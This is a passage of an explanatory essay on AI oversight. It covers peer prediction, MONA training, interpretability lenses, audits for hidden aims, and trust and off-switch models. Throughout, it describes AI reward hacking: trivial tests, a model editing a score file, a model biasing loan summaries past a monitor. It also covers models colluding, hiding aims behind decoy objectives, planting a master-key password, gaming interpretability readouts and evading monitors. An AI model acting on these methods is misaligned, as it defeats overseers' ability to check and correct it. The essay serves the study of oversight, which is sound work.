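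The correlation between peer prediction scores and accuracy also varied by subject. It was 0.80 across topics in mathematics, 0.02 in the humanities and −0.56 in general knowledge. The method therefore does worst on some of the subjective questions that proofs and debate also handle badly. When the researchers used experts with 3 or 7 billion parameters to pick out correct answers, the scores slightly favored incorrect ones, while a judge with 7 billion parameters did better than any version of peer prediction. An overseer who has a capable judge she trusts may do better to use that judge instead.

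### Collusion and shared errors

The proofs show that no participant gains by lying when the others are honest. If both AI systems in the example always report the opposite of what they find, they still agree 68% of the time and score 0.07, the same as if both were honest.

Peer prediction can reward shared errors even when the systems haven't agreed to deceive. Suppose each system is still right 80% of the time, but both now make their mistakes on the same programs. They always agree, so their scores rise to 0.31 although they are no more accurate. If one of them stopped making these mistakes, they would agree in only 80% of cases and its score would fall to about 0.16, penalising it for becoming more accurate. The same could happen to an honest model among human simulators, which answer with what a person would believe and so predict one another well.

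Qiu and colleagues tested groups of four copies of one model. With a 7-billion-parameter expert, honest answers scored higher when one copy was deceptive, but deceptive answers scored higher when two or three were. With a much smaller expert, honest answers still scored higher when the group was evenly split, but results were inconsistent when three of the four were deceptive. The researchers leave protection against collusion as an open problem. An overseer can reduce the risk by using models from different developers, though the AI judges that accepted the same wrong programs came from more than one model family.

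### Approving steps without rewarding results

An AI doesn't need a partner to collude with if its earlier actions can help its later ones. In ordinary reinforcement learning, a reward at the end of a task also strengthens the steps that led to it. This can teach the AI to use an early step to weaken a later check. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, propose a form of training that removes this incentive. The name stands for "myopic optimization with non-myopic approval". Each step earns only

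immediate reward + overseer's approval

The optimisation is myopic because later rewards don't affect the step's training signal, but the overseer's approval is non-myopic because she considers where the step is likely to lead. She has to base her approval on her own expectations, not on what happens afterwards.

Suppose an AI writes tests for a program, then writes the program. The overseer checks that the tests are correct but not that they are thorough, so she gives 0.9 points to thorough and trivial tests alike. The program then passes 70% of the thorough tests or 100% of the trivial ones, which adds 0.7 or 1 point. Ordinary training uses the total, which is 1.6 for thorough tests and 1.9 for trivial ones, so it favours trivial tests. MONA scores the choice of tests using only the overseer's 0.9, so it gives the AI no reason to prefer trivial tests, even though the overseer hasn't noticed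 the problem.

Farquhar and colleagues ran a version of this with a language model. After about 500 rounds of ordinary training, the model would write the same trivial test ten times. For a sorting task, it tested only a list already in order, then wrote a program that returned its input unchanged. The model trained with MONA earned less reward but wrote programs that did better on separate, thorough tests.

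In a second experiment, a model summarised loan applications without mentioning nationality, then decided on each loan from its summary alone. The researchers designed the data so that nationality always determined the right decision, while the applicant's finances indicated it only 70% of the time. A model that didn't use nationality could earn an average reward of at most 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.4. The ordinarily trained model exceeded this by describing English applicants more critically than Welsh ones, and a monitor that checked for mentions of nationality didn't detect it. The model trained with MONA scored about 0.4, and switching an applicant's nationality didn't affect its decisions.

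The third experiment used a simple grid game in which an agent should push one box into a hole. A camera ends the game when it detects a box going in, but the agent can block the camera and score twice. Heath (2026), in *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox*, reports from the original project's data that an ordinarily trained agent cheated 91.5% of the time and one trained with MONA never did. The MONA agent was trained using approval from a perfect calculation of the intended strategy. When Heath replaced that calculation with a model that had learned to approve moves, the best version still didn't cheat, but it did the task properly only 11.9% of the time, compared with 99.9% with the calculated approval. Heath attributes the drop to too little training, so this small study doesn't settle whether learned approval can work well.

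### What approval gives up and what it leaves open

An agent trained with MONA will usually earn less reward than one trained in the ordinary way, because MONA teaches only strategies whose merit the overseer can foresee. Farquhar and colleagues give the example of move 37 in the second game between the Go program AlphaGo and the champion Lee Sedol. Top players first thought the move was a mistake and later recognised it as brilliant. An overseer who approved moves by her own judgment would probably have discouraged it. Accepting less reward makes more sense where a strategy that nobody understands could do serious harm.

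In early 2025, Farquhar and colleagues advised against using MONA for the systems of the time, because they considered the systems too weak and the stakes too low to need it. That advice soon became outdated, since agents attacked Hugging Face the following year.

MONA only partly protects an overseer from an AI that predicts her approval. Farquhar and colleagues prove that it removes the incentive to influence later rewards but leaves the incentive to influence the approval of the current step. An AI that knows what she misses can therefore still learn to submit a bad step that looks good to her. Sycophancy, for example, can occur in a single reply. However, the AI no longer benefits from predicting how she will react several steps later and preparing for it now. It might still pursue such a plan if it acquired the aim from another part of its training.

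An overseer can make each step easier to judge by making it smaller. Asking the AI to explain each step may also help, but Farquhar and colleagues warn that this gives the AI another way to win undeserved approval.

Replacing the overseer with a better forecaster can bring the original problem back. Farquhar and colleagues based approval on the decisions that a fixed copy of the loan model made from each summary. The trained model learned to sway that copy through the tone of its summaries, and nationality affected the decisions again. A prediction market could fail similarly. Traders who spotted the hidden signal would correctly forecast a high reward, and the overseer would approve the summary without knowing why it scored well.

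## Giving the overseer a better model of the AI

An overseer who approves an AI's steps one at a time can reward only what she understands. She can try to understand more, rather than design incentives around the gaps in her understanding, by studying how the AI works, auditing it for hidden aims and using other AI systems as assistants.

### Knowing more about each action

Paul Christiano called the underlying difficulty the informed oversight problem. It arises when an AI learns to maximise an overseer's ratings. Arbital's *Informed oversight* gives a formal condition for this to be safe: her rating must be such a good estimate of an action's value that the AI can't improve on it. Roughly,

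the AI's best estimate of (her rating − the true value) = 0

for every action the AI considers. She can still make mistakes, but the AI can't predict in which direction, so it does best by trying to do what she wants.

She may not meet this condition even if she is more capable than the AI. Suppose she wants original paintings. She gives 6 points for an original, 10 for a copied masterpiece that she takes for an original, and 0 for a copy she recognises. She knows 95% of all published paintings and the AI knows 1%. If the AI copies one at random, she will probably recognise it, so copying earns only 0.5 points on average. But whenever she doesn't recognise the copy, the AI knows more about that painting than she does, because it knows how it made the picture and she sees only the result. If the AI also learns which paintings she doesn't know, it can earn 10 points every time by copying one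 of those.

An AI can create such a gap by its own reasoning. It could think of a long, random password, scramble it with a standard one-way function and store the result in a login program so that the password works as a master key. Scrambling the password takes a moment, but nobody knows a practical way to reverse it. Even an overseer far more capable than the AI could read every line of the program and still not know whether the stored value was meaningless filler or allowed the AI to log in.

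An overseer who rejects every action whose consequences she doesn't fully understand will reject almost every useful action. It may be better for her to find out how the AI arrived at the action.

### Written and unwritten reasoning

The easiest way for an overseer to learn about an AI is to read its written reasoning, which METR's investigators used to infer why agents had attacked Hugging Face. But an AI that expects people to read its reasoning may tailor it to them, and GPT-6.2 Astra evaded monitors better than its predecessor in some tests.

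Models can also work things out without writing them down. Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026) describes an experiment in which researchers asked Claude to calculate 3² − 2 in its head while copying a sentence about a painting. Claude wrote only the sentence, but the researchers found "nine" and then "seven" in its internal activity.

They used a method called the Jacobian lens, set out in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*. A language model processes text in a series of layers. The lens estimates how a small change at one layer affects what the model will say, now or later, averaged over a thousand prompts. Leaving out a rescaling step, the calculation is

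word scores = U × J × h

where h is the model's internal state at that layer, J translates it into its average effect on the final layer, and U turns the final layer into a score for each word. The top-scoring words give a rough list of the concepts that the model is ready to talk about.

Claude also reasons with these concepts. The researchers asked it how many legs the animal that spins webs has. "Spider" appeared in the readout, and Claude answered 8. When they replaced the internal pattern for "spider" with the one for "ant", it answered 6. Removing the most active patterns of this kind left Claude's writing fluent but reduced its success at multi-step reasoning almost to zero.

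The lens has revealed some misbehaviour. In an audit before the release of Claude Opus 4.6, the model was supposed to improve a system's performance score but instead edited the file that recorded it. The lens showed "manipulation" in the model's internal activity as it typed the false figures. In a model that researchers had trained to sabotage code, the lens showed "secretly" and "fraud" at the start of responses to ordinary coding requests. These are selected examples, so they don't show how often the lens would miss a hidden aim or raise a false alarm.

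### How much control an AI has over its internals

Training on human approval rewards outputs that look good but doesn't directly reward internal activity that looks good. A model also can't choose its internal state word by word, as it chooses its text. The AI has therefore had less opportunity to tailor that state to its overseer, who can use it as evidence if she can read it.

But the AI has some control over what the lens shows. When researchers told Claude to concentrate on citrus fruits while it copied a sentence, "orange" appeared in the readout. Telling it not to think about a concept made the concept appear less strongly than telling it to think about it, but much more strongly than not mentioning it at all. An AI that knew about the lens might therefore find it easier to add innocent concepts than to remove incriminating ones. Removing those could also make it worse at carrying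 out a complicated plan.

The lens may not reveal that a model is exploiting an evaluator's blind spot if the model does so without planning, because training selected for it. According to Anthropic, the patterns the lens reads make up less than a tenth of Claude's internal activity. In another experiment, researchers gave Claude a passage in Spanish and swapped its internal pattern for "Spanish" with the one for "French". Claude then said that the passage was in French, but when asked to continue it, wrote fluent Spanish. Unplanned exploitation might likewise not depend on the patterns the lens reads.

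Developers could also destroy this source of evidence by training against it. In one experiment, researchers trained a model to state ethical principles when interrupted and asked to reflect. Words such as "honest" and "integrity" then appeared in its internal activity, and it behaved better even when nobody interrupted it. The result is encouraging, but it also shows that training can change what the lens shows. If developers penalised a model whenever "fraud" appeared, it might learn to commit fraud in a way the lens can't detect. They can reduce this risk by using the lens only for audits, but then they can't use it to correct the model directly.

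### Audits of models with hidden aims

In a blind audit, investigators look for an objective that other researchers have planted in a model. Three of four human teams found the hidden objective in an audit run by Marks and colleagues (2025), according to *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026). In another audit, by Taylor and colleagues (2025), auditors without access to the models' internals couldn't identify which models were deliberately underperforming.

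People can't repeat an audit once they know the answer, so Sheshadri and colleagues used an AI investigator, Claude Haiku 4.5. They built 56 models, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions, and trained them not to confess. The investigator questioned a model and then made ten guesses about its hidden behaviour. The audit succeeded if any guess was right.

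| What the investigator could use | Successful audits |
|---|---|
| Ordinary conversation | 35.5% |
| Conversation, plus many text openings for the model to continue outside the chat format | 58.0% |
| Conversation, plus changes to the model's internal state meant to make it honest | 22.3% |

The honesty intervention backfired because models often reported faults they didn't have, and the investigator followed these false leads. Other tools that used the models' internals helped with some models, but none worked as well overall as the text openings.

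Success also depended on how the models had learned their hidden behaviour. Across all tools, audits succeeded 51.3% of the time on the easiest group, which had learned the behaviour from documents describing it, and 22.2% of the time on models that had learned it from example conversations and whose training had then penalised confessions. On this second group, no tool improved on ordinary conversation by more than 2.1 percentage points. An overseer doesn't know which group a real model would resemble.

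Repeating an audit helps less than these averages suggest, because the investigator tended to miss the same things each time. If each audit independently had a 35.5% chance of success, five would find the secret 89% of the time. Using conversation alone, the investigator discovered a hidden concern for animal welfare in 60 of 64 audits but excessive deference to users in only 17. When it could also read the results of Petri, a tool that runs prepared scenarios, it found the deference in 41 audits and the concern for animals in only 37. An overseer may therefore learn more by adding a different method than by repeating the same one.

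The investigator also had trouble interpreting good evidence. One model cheated on programming problems by writing code that worked only for the test cases. An internal readout showed concepts related to the format of competitive programming problems, but the investigator asked generic questions about puzzles and missed the cheating. A stronger investigator might do better. But this one knew there was something to find, and Sheshadri and colleagues warn that planted behaviours may be easier to detect than those that arise more diffusely in training.

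Other methods for reading a model's internals have produced mixed but promising results. *Activation Oracles* (2025) presents a model trained to answer questions about another model's internal activity. When the second model was keeping a word secret, the first identified the word 21% of the time, versus 4% for the best earlier interpretability method.

*Reference Feature Atlases for Mechanistic Auditing of Language Models* (2026) describes audits of two models with planted aims, including promoting a fictional dessert called Lunaria Mousse. The internal features that best distinguished promotional answers from ordinary ones directly named the dessert. But the researchers found these features by comparing prompts that triggered the aim with prompts that didn't, so an overseer who doesn't know what triggers a hidden aim would first have to find out.

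Developers could instead train models to admit their hidden objectives, an approach that *Spilling the Beans* (2025) explores. In one scenario, a model secretly books only American Airlines flights, although they cost far more, and then faces questions about its aims. The researchers also gave models decoy objectives that would explain their suspicious actions without revealing their real objectives. An overseer who accepted a decoy would think she understood the AI but would mispredict it.

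### Assistants that learn to predict one AI

An overseer could use an AI assistant trained to predict the AI she oversees. *Foundation Models for Oversight*, from the research organisation Transluce, proposes building one from the results of experiments on a single model. The plan is to run about 100,000 experimental programs on about 10,000 inputs each, which would give about a billion results.

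One such experiment tests for sandbagging by giving a model the same tasks with and without a label announcing a safety evaluation. An AI judge rates the answers from 0 to 10, and an average score more than 1.5 points lower on the labelled tasks counts as sandbagging. After training on many such results, the assistant would suggest kinds of task likely to produce this gap, and the overseer could run the experiment to check.

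The plan would give overseers unlimited queries, the advantage the Go attacker had over KataGo. Transluce argues that its training data can't be wrong because each result comes from running the program, but a correctly recorded output can still be misleading. If the AI judge overrates a certain kind of bad answer, the assistant will learn to predict the judge's mistake. The overseer also has to think of the right experiments or rely on the assistant to do so.

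### When checkers make the same mistakes

An assistant is less useful if it misses the same errors as the overseen AI. Suppose two checkers each miss 10% of errors. If their failures are independent, 0.1 × 0.1 = 1% of errors get past both. If they always fail on the same cases, 10% get past both, and the second checker catches nothing that the first missed.

Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, propose a measure of how far two models' mistakes overlap, which they call CAPA. It works like Cohen's kappa, except that the expected agreement is what two independent models of the same accuracy would reach. CAPA also uses the probabilities that models give to each answer, and doesn't count two different wrong answers as agreement. In the simplest case, where each checker just says whether something is an error, the two checkers above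 would agree 82% of the time if they were independent. If κ is their CAPA score, the share of errors that both miss is

1% + 9% × κ

With κ at 0.5, both miss the same 5.5%. A second checker can therefore lose most of its benefit well before the two become identical.

Goel and colleagues had nine AI judges mark answers from 39 models without seeing the correct answers. Judges gave higher marks to models whose mistakes resembled their own (an average correlation of 0.84). This was partly because more accurate models also tended to resemble the judges more, but correlations of 0.35–0.65 remained after the researchers controlled for accuracy. For example, one judge from the Qwen family marked 71% of a small Qwen model's answers correct and 67% of a Llama model's, although the Llama model scored higher on multiple-choice versions of the questions (51% to 41%).

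The researchers also compared 130 models and found that more capable ones made more similar mistakes, even when they came from different developers. If this trend continues, AI checkers will become less independent as people rely on them more. It would also weaken chains of overseers, which work partly because the overseers fail independently of one another. The study used multiple-choice questions and models from early 2025 or earlier, so the trend may not hold for current systems doing open-ended work.

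These findings create a trade-off in choosing an assistant. A copy of the overseen AI might best predict what the AI will do, but would probably share its blind spots. A very different model would be more likely to notice the AI's mistakes but might understand it less well. An overseer could use the copy to forecast the AI's behaviour and the different model to check its work.

### A legal duty to understand

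Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act requires that the people who oversee a high-risk AI system be able to properly understand its capacities and limits. Ordinary overseers may struggle to do this. In the study by Popowski and colleagues, participants did little better than chance at predicting most of the ranking algorithms, even after seeing examples of their output.

Understanding the AI may not be enough either. Passi and Singh (2026) studied the oversight of AI agents in a computational biology laboratory in *The Oversight Fallacy*. They list four components of effective oversight, including adequate knowledge of a system's capabilities and limitations and sufficient observation of the system. Agents work quickly and across many systems, so a small mistake can spread through a whole workflow.

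Descriptions of a system's capacities could also include how well it predicts its overseers. A developer could ask the system to forecast a reviewer's verdicts on a set of outputs, including some that she is known to misjudge, and compare its accuracy on those with its accuracy on the rest. High accuracy on the misjudged outputs would indicate that the system can find her blind spots, but low accuracy would be less informative, because a system that gains from her confidence might deliberately forecast badly.

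## Trusting an agent whose actions cannot be predicted

An overseer can learn a lot about an AI and still be unable to predict what it will do next. People often rely on agents whose actions they cannot predict. A patient may not know which drug a specialist will choose, yet have good reason to expect that it will help. Whether an overseer can trust an AI in the same way depends on what else she knows about it.

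### Expecting a win without knowing the moves

The programmers of Deep Blue, the IBM chess program that beat the world champion Garry Kasparov, couldn't have predicted its exact moves. If they could, they would have been able to play as well as Deep Blue by making those moves themselves. Arbital's *Vinge's Principle* generalises this to any task too complicated for perfect play, where less intelligent agents can't predict the exact moves of more intelligent ones. The principle is named after the science fiction writer Vernor Vinge, who was once told by an editor that neither he nor anyone else could write a story about a person with superhuman intelligence.

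Deep Blue's programmers couldn't predict its moves, but they knew it would try to win and had good reason to expect it to play well. Arbital's *Vingean uncertainty* describes this state of mind, in which someone can't predict a more capable agent's actions but can predict something about their outcome. As a chess program gets stronger, an observer becomes less sure of its next move but more sure of the final result.

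Vinge's principle implies that an overseer can't fully predict an AI that is better than she is at a complicated task, but not that the AI can predict her, which modelling asymmetry also requires. The strongest chess programs, for example, were worse at predicting human moves than a program trained to predict them. The principle also doesn't apply to simple tasks. Anyone who knows how to play noughts and crosses perfectly won't be surprised by a superhuman player's moves.

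A reader of Arbital's page correctly objects that someone with enough time could predict every Deep Blue move by doing its calculations on paper, which amounts to running the program slowly. An overseer with a copy of an AI can likewise run it to see what it does in a given situation, but she has to think of the situation first.

### A random player with the same forecast

Arbital compares Deep Blue with an imaginary player called RandomBlue. Before each of RandomBlue's moves, you estimate the probability that Deep Blue would make each legal move. RandomBlue then picks a move at random according to those probabilities. Your forecast of the next move is the same for both players, but you should expect Deep Blue to win and RandomBlue to lose.

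The difference builds up over the game. Suppose you give Deep Blue's actual move a 30% chance on each turn. RandomBlue then has a 0.3⁵, or about 0.2%, chance of making the same move as Deep Blue five times in a row. Some of RandomBlue's other moves may be nearly as good, but it will eventually blunder.

A surprising move also means something different depending on which player makes it. If Deep Blue makes a move that you thought very unlikely, it has probably found something you missed, so you should expect to lose sooner. If RandomBlue makes the same move, it has probably picked a bad move at random, and your chances improve. Similarly, an overseer might take an AI's odd action for a mistake because it makes no sense to her, when the AI has found a way to achieve its goal.

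### Strategies nobody has imagined

In chess, an observer can at least list every legal move. *Cognitive uncontainability* (Yudkowsky, 2015) describes a more general difficulty, in which a person can't hold all of an agent's possible strategies in her mind. A strong chess program is uncontainable in this sense for a novice, but only within the game. She knows that it won't do anything outside the game, such as knock the pieces over, so losing is the worst outcome she faces.

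An agent can be uncontainable without being more intelligent than its overseer. It may surprise people by searching among options they rarely consider, even though it is less competent overall. In the strongest form of uncontainability, the agent uses facts that the overseer doesn't know, so she wouldn't recognise its plan as good even if she saw it. Yudkowsky gives the example of showing a sketch of an air conditioner to someone from the 11th century who wanted to cool a house.

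Uncontainability is a greater problem for an overseer than an unpredictable choice among known options. The principal in the bonus example could have allowed for an agent who might work or slack, but she lost money because she had never considered that the agent might resort to faking. Even a task that looks like a closed game may not be one, as the attack on Hugging Face showed.

### Capability, known goals and shared goals

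Someone playing against Deep Blue can be as sure as its programmers that it will win, but this doesn't reassure her. An overseer can be reassured by an agent whose actions she can't predict only if she believes that the agent is capable, that she knows its goal, and that she shares that goal.

An overseer who knows the agent's goal but doesn't share it can expect the agent to succeed at her expense. If she doesn't know the goal, she may still expect the agent to succeed at something. Arbital gives the example of finding a huge, well-designed alien machine. Superconducting cables in it would suggest that its makers wanted to carry power efficiently, even if nobody could tell what the power was for.

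Greater capability can make an agent worse for its overseer if she has doubts about its goal. Suppose an AI achieves what it is trying to achieve with probability c, and failure is worth nothing either way. If it shares her goal, its success is worth 10 to her. If it doesn't, its success costs her 100. If she is 90% sure that it shares her goal, its expected value to her is

c × (0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 100) = −c

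So an AI that succeeds 99% of the time is worse for her than one that succeeds half the time. If she were 95% sure, the value would be 4.5c and she would want the more capable AI. She would prefer the more capable AI whenever she was more than about 91% sure.

Deep Blue's programmers knew its goal because they had written the rule it used to compare positions. In *Vingean reflection*, Yudkowsky calls their belief that it was trying to win "well-justified but abstract". Nobody writes such a rule for a language model. Its aims, if it has any, come from training, so overseers have to infer them from other evidence, such as the model's internal activity.

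Overseers could also look at what the AI's past actions have achieved. If a simple description fits all of those results, it may describe the AI's goal, and overseers can then expect similar results without predicting any particular action. But they can't use past results to distinguish between two goals that have always led to the same results. An AI that wants to do good work and one that wants its work approved will have identical records until they reach a task where the overseer can't recognise bad work. The AI may also have recognised when it was being tested, which would make a clean test record less reliable.

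Confidence in an AI's capability can be mistaken too. Wins against strong players were a good guide to how the Go program KataGo would do against ordinary opponents, but not against a program trained to find its weaknesses.

### Approving a successor

The same problem arises when an AI designs another AI or rewrites its own code. Soares and Fallenstein (2014), in *Agent Foundations for Aligning Machine Intelligence with Human Interests*, point out that people may build a moderately intelligent system that then creates a far more intelligent one. The safety of the later system would depend on how well the earlier one reasoned about it. The earlier system couldn't check what its successor would do in every situation, because if it could, the successor would be no more intelligent than it was.

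*Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI* (Yudkowsky and Herreshoff, 2013) studies agents that approve the construction of similar agents. They are called tiling agents because a desirable property, such as a goal, should repeat from one agent to the next like a pattern of tiles. These agents reason by formal proof, and one might try to argue: "My successor acts only after proving that the action is safe. Whatever it proves is true. So whatever it does will be safe." This argument would let the agent trust its successor without predicting any of its actions.

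The difficult step is showing that whatever the successor proves is true. If the agent and its successor use the same axioms and rules of proof, called T, the agent would have to use T to prove, for every statement φ, that if T proves φ, then φ is true.

A theorem by the logician Martin Löb implies that no consistent system T that can express ordinary arithmetic can prove, for every statement φ, "if T proves φ, then φ". The theorem states that whenever T proves this for a particular φ, T also proves φ itself. If T proved it for every φ, T would therefore prove every statement, including that 1 = 2.

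The proof relies on a sentence that refers to itself. Logicians can construct a sentence L that is equivalent to "if T proves L, then φ". The argument then runs as follows:

1. If T proved L, it could confirm that it had done so, and L would then give it φ. So if T proves L, T proves φ. T can follow this reasoning itself.
2. T has also vouched for itself on φ: if T proves φ, then φ.
3. Putting these together, T concludes that if T proves L, then φ. But that is L, so T has now proved L.
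4. By the first step, T therefore proves φ.

Nothing in this argument depends on whether φ is true.

An agent can avoid the problem by trusting only weaker systems. If we add to T an axiom stating that everything T proves is true, the enlarged system can prove that T is sound but still cannot prove its own soundness, so a successor would have to do without the extra axiom. An agent that started with ten layers of such axioms could approve a chain of ten successors, each with fewer axioms than the one before, but the last could not approve a successor of its own.

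A human overseer doesn't decide by formal proof, so Löb's theorem doesn't stop her from trusting an AI. The theorem could matter if she wants proof that an AI will build only safe successors, since the AI would then have to reason about systems like itself. Soares and Fallenstein mention partial solutions to this problem in simple models.

It is less clear how much the obstacle affects agents that reason with probabilities. Stuart Armstrong observed in 2013 that Löb's theorem doesn't hold for probabilistic reasoning, but Soares and Fallenstein report that many related obstacles also arose in early attempts to combine logic with probability. Both can be right, because an agent that assigns probabilities to claims about its own probabilities still faces problems of self-reference.

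### Trust as not wanting to make changes

*Understanding Trust* (Demski, Hsia and Rapoport, 2025) builds on Armstrong's observation. It defines one agent as trusting another if the first would not prefer to modify the second when given the opportunity. Trust in this sense depends on which changes are possible. A developer who can only keep a model or delete it may choose to keep it. If she could also remove its tendency to flatter, she might do that, in which case she trusts the model relative to the first set of options but not the second.

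This definition applies in both directions. People may trust an AI to act without their changing it, and an AI may be content to let people make their own choices, including the choice to shut it down. Meeting the definition does not show that the trust is deserved, because an AI that predicted its overseer well might behave so that she never wanted to change it.

Demski and colleagues asked when an agent would trust its own later decisions. Their agents follow updateless decision theory, proposed by Wei Dai, in which an agent takes the action it would have wanted to commit to before learning its situation. Suppose a perfect predictor tosses a fair coin. If it lands heads, the predictor asks you for $10. If it lands tails, the predictor gives you $100, but only if you would have paid after heads. Before the toss, committing to pay is worth $45 on average, so an updateless agent pays if the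 coin lands heads. An agent that expected to refuse would want, before the toss, to bind itself to pay, which gives it a reason to modify itself.

Their first theorem concerns an agent that settles its response to every possible situation in a single calculation. Such an agent has no reason to modify itself, provided that the results depend only on what it does and not on how it came to do it. But the agent never has to trust a later decision, because it has already made every decision. Powerful agents are unlikely to work like this, since they have to do some new thinking in new situations.

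The other two theorems concern an agent that chooses each action separately. The second assumes that the agent never makes a set of choices that each look right given the others but are wrong as a whole. Demski and colleagues find this theorem unsatisfying because the agent's trust follows almost directly from the assumption.

The third theorem makes the agent reason about how its later self will decide. It concludes that the agent never strictly prefers an action that modifies itself, on five assumptions:

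- A modification can change only one of the agent's responses, and can't force further modifications.
- Forcing a later action is worth exactly as much as choosing it freely.
- The later action that looks best alone is also the best one to combine with the agent's present choice.
- The agent knows that its later self will choose whatever has the highest expected value, without knowing what that will be.
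- The agent expects a choice made in this way to be worth at least as much as the best specific choice it could name.

Suppose a delivery robot loads its van today and can choose tomorrow's route either today or tomorrow. The best combination of a load and a specific route is worth 9, so fixing the route today can't be worth more than 9. If the robot leaves the route open, it knows only that its later self will pick the route it then rates highest. Under the last assumption, the robot must value leaving the route open at 9 or more when combined with the right load, so it gains nothing by fixing the route today. If it valued leaving the route open at only 8, perhaps because the later calculation might go wrong, it would gain 1 by fixing the route today, and the theorem would fail.

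Demski and colleagues concede that this assumption is "almost a violation of the Vingean Principle". They compare it to knowing how good your next chess move will be before you know what it is. The agent doesn't have to predict its action, but its estimate of the result must either be as accurate as if it had, or be too high. *Understanding Trust* traces this weakness partly to a problem that Demski and Garrabrant describe in *Embedded Agency* (2019). An agent is part of the world it reasons about, so its model of that world has to fit inside the world.

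A working note, *Tiling Without Omniscience Dynamizing Faith in Joint Argmax*, relaxes the assumption. In its calculation, an error in valuing the later choice carries through the proof without growing, so a robot that undervalued the open choice by at most 1 would gain at most 1 by fixing the route. The agent would come to trust itself fully only if, as it learned, the error shrank to zero for all its later choices at once.

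An overseer is in a weaker position than the robot, which knows how its later self will decide and shares its goals. The overseer of a trained model can't assume that she knows how it will decide or that it shares her goals, so even with a perfected theorem of this kind, she would still need to find out what the AI wants. Demski and colleagues say that such theorems still have a long way to go before they can yield significant practical advice.

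### Deciding with someone else's opinions

Philosophers have also asked when it is rational to rely on an expert's judgment without knowing what it will be. A natural answer is that you should adopt the expert's opinion once you learn it. For example, if she thinks there is a 70% chance of rain, you should think so too.

*Deference Done Better* (Dorst, Levinstein and colleagues, 2021) explains why this rule fails for modest experts, who aren't certain that their own opinions are the ones to rely on. Suppose an expert is 70% sure that her opinions are. If you learn that they are, you should be 100% sure of it, so you can't adopt her 70%.

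Other philosophers have suggested adopting the opinion the expert would hold if she too learned that she was the expert. But this rule allows you to defer to someone who is always wrong. Suppose exactly one of two claims is true and you think them equally likely, while the expert always gives the false one an 80% chance. If she learned that her opinions were the expert's, she could work out that the claim she favoured was false, so the rule is satisfied. Yet if you let her choose your bets using her actual opinions, you would lose every time.

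Dorst and colleagues propose that deferring to an expert means preferring to make any decision using her opinions instead of your own. They prove that this is equivalent to expecting her estimates to be more accurate than yours on every reasonable measure. You don't have to know what she thinks, so the account suits an agent whose conclusions you can't predict.

This account also separates trust in an AI's opinions from trust in its goals. An overseer still judges decisions by what she wants and takes only the probabilities from the expert. She could therefore benefit from the opinions of an AI whose goals she didn't share, if she could find out what those opinions were. But the AI may report something other than what it believes, as a human simulator does, so she needs evidence about how accurate its reports are.

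An AI that chooses what its overseer sees can easily distort her evidence. Suppose it makes 1,000 forecasts and gets 600 right. If it shows her 100 of its successes, she will think it is never wrong. If it has to commit to all 1,000 first and she then draws 100 at random, she will find about 60 correct. This is much better evidence, provided she can check the answers without relying on the AI.

Even a genuine record of accuracy may not justify deferring to an AI on every decision. Suppose an AI labels 1,000 programs safe or unsafe, and the overseer releases those it calls safe. She gains 10 for each safe program she releases and loses 10 for each ordinary unsafe one. Of 990 ordinary programs, half are safe, and the AI labels 90% of each kind correctly. She gains 3,960 from following its labels on these, and would have gained nothing by releasing all or none of them. The other ten programs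 are unsafe because they would give the AI more freedom, and she loses 500 for each one she releases. The AI calls all ten safe, so she loses 5,000 on them and 1,040 overall, although 89% of its labels are correct.

A random sample of 100 programs would have a 35% chance of containing none of those ten. If it contained one, she would see it as one more mistake among about ten ordinary ones.

Dorst and colleagues note that people often defer on some questions but not others. You might trust a weather forecaster about tomorrow's rain but not about whether to throw out your bananas. The overseer could likewise rely on the AI for ordinary programs and decide about the other ten herself, if she could identify them. To do so, she would need some idea of what goals the AI might have. The easiest decisions for her to reserve are those about the AI's own permissions and monitoring, because many different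 goals would give it a reason to mislead her about them.

### The off-switch game from the AI's side

An AI may also have to decide whether to trust its overseer. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan et al., 2016) models a robot that wants what a person wants but isn't sure what that is. The robot can carry out its plan at once, bypassing the person's control, or it can tell her the plan and wait for her to allow it or switch the robot off. It can also switch itself off, which is worth 0.

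Suppose the plan is worth either +10 or −10 to her, and the AI gives +10 a probability of 0.9. Acting at once is then worth

0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 10 = 8

If she always recognises whether the plan is good, deferring is worth 0.9 × 10 = 9, because she stops it in the cases where it would have done harm. Now suppose she makes the wrong choice with probability e, whether the plan is good or bad. Deferring is then worth

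0.9 × (1 − e) × 10 − 0.1 × e × 10 = 9 − 10e

So deferring helps only if e is below 0.1. In general, the overseer's error rate must be lower than the probability that the AI is wrong about the plan. The more confident the AI is, the more accurate the overseer must be for the AI to have a reason to defer.

| AI's confidence that the plan is good | Value of acting at once | Value of deferring if she errs 5% of the time | Error rate below which deferring pays |
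|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 2 | 5.5 | 40% |
| 90% | 8 | 8.5 | 10% |
| 95% | 9 | 9 | 5% |
| 99% | 9.8 | 9.4 | 1% |

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that deferring to a perfectly rational person is never worse than the alternatives, and is strictly better if the robot is unsure whether the plan is good or bad. At the other extreme, they imagine a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool. The car's objective is clear and the child is a poor judge of driving, so giving the child an off switch would be irresponsible. The danger is that an AI may come to regard its overseers as equally poor judges of its actions. A later paper, *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017), extends the analysis to any beliefs the robot might have and any pattern of human errors.

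The AI's choice also depends on which errors the person makes. In the example, stopping a good plan and allowing a bad one each lose 10, but 90% of plans are good. If she never allows a bad plan, the AI does better by deferring as long as she stops fewer than 11% of the good ones. If she allows half of the bad ones, that limit falls to about 5.6%. And if the AI knows that she allows every bad plan of a certain kind, it gains nothing by asking her about plans of that kind, however good her judgment is about other plans.

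The AI has more reason to defer when the stakes are higher. If a bad plan would cause a loss of 1,000 instead of 10, and the overseer errs 5% of the time, the AI should defer unless it is more than 99.95% confident. But this also assumes that the AI's confidence is justified, and an overconfident AI could pass that threshold.

### When the AI already knows the answer

The robot defers because the person's choice tells it something about what she wants. If her choice were unrelated to the plan's value, like a random power cut, deferring would never be better than the best of the other options. For a robot whose beliefs about the plan's value follow a bell curve with mean μ and variance σ², Hadfield-Menell and colleagues express the benefit of deferring as

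σ² × responsiveness − |μ| × chance of being overruled

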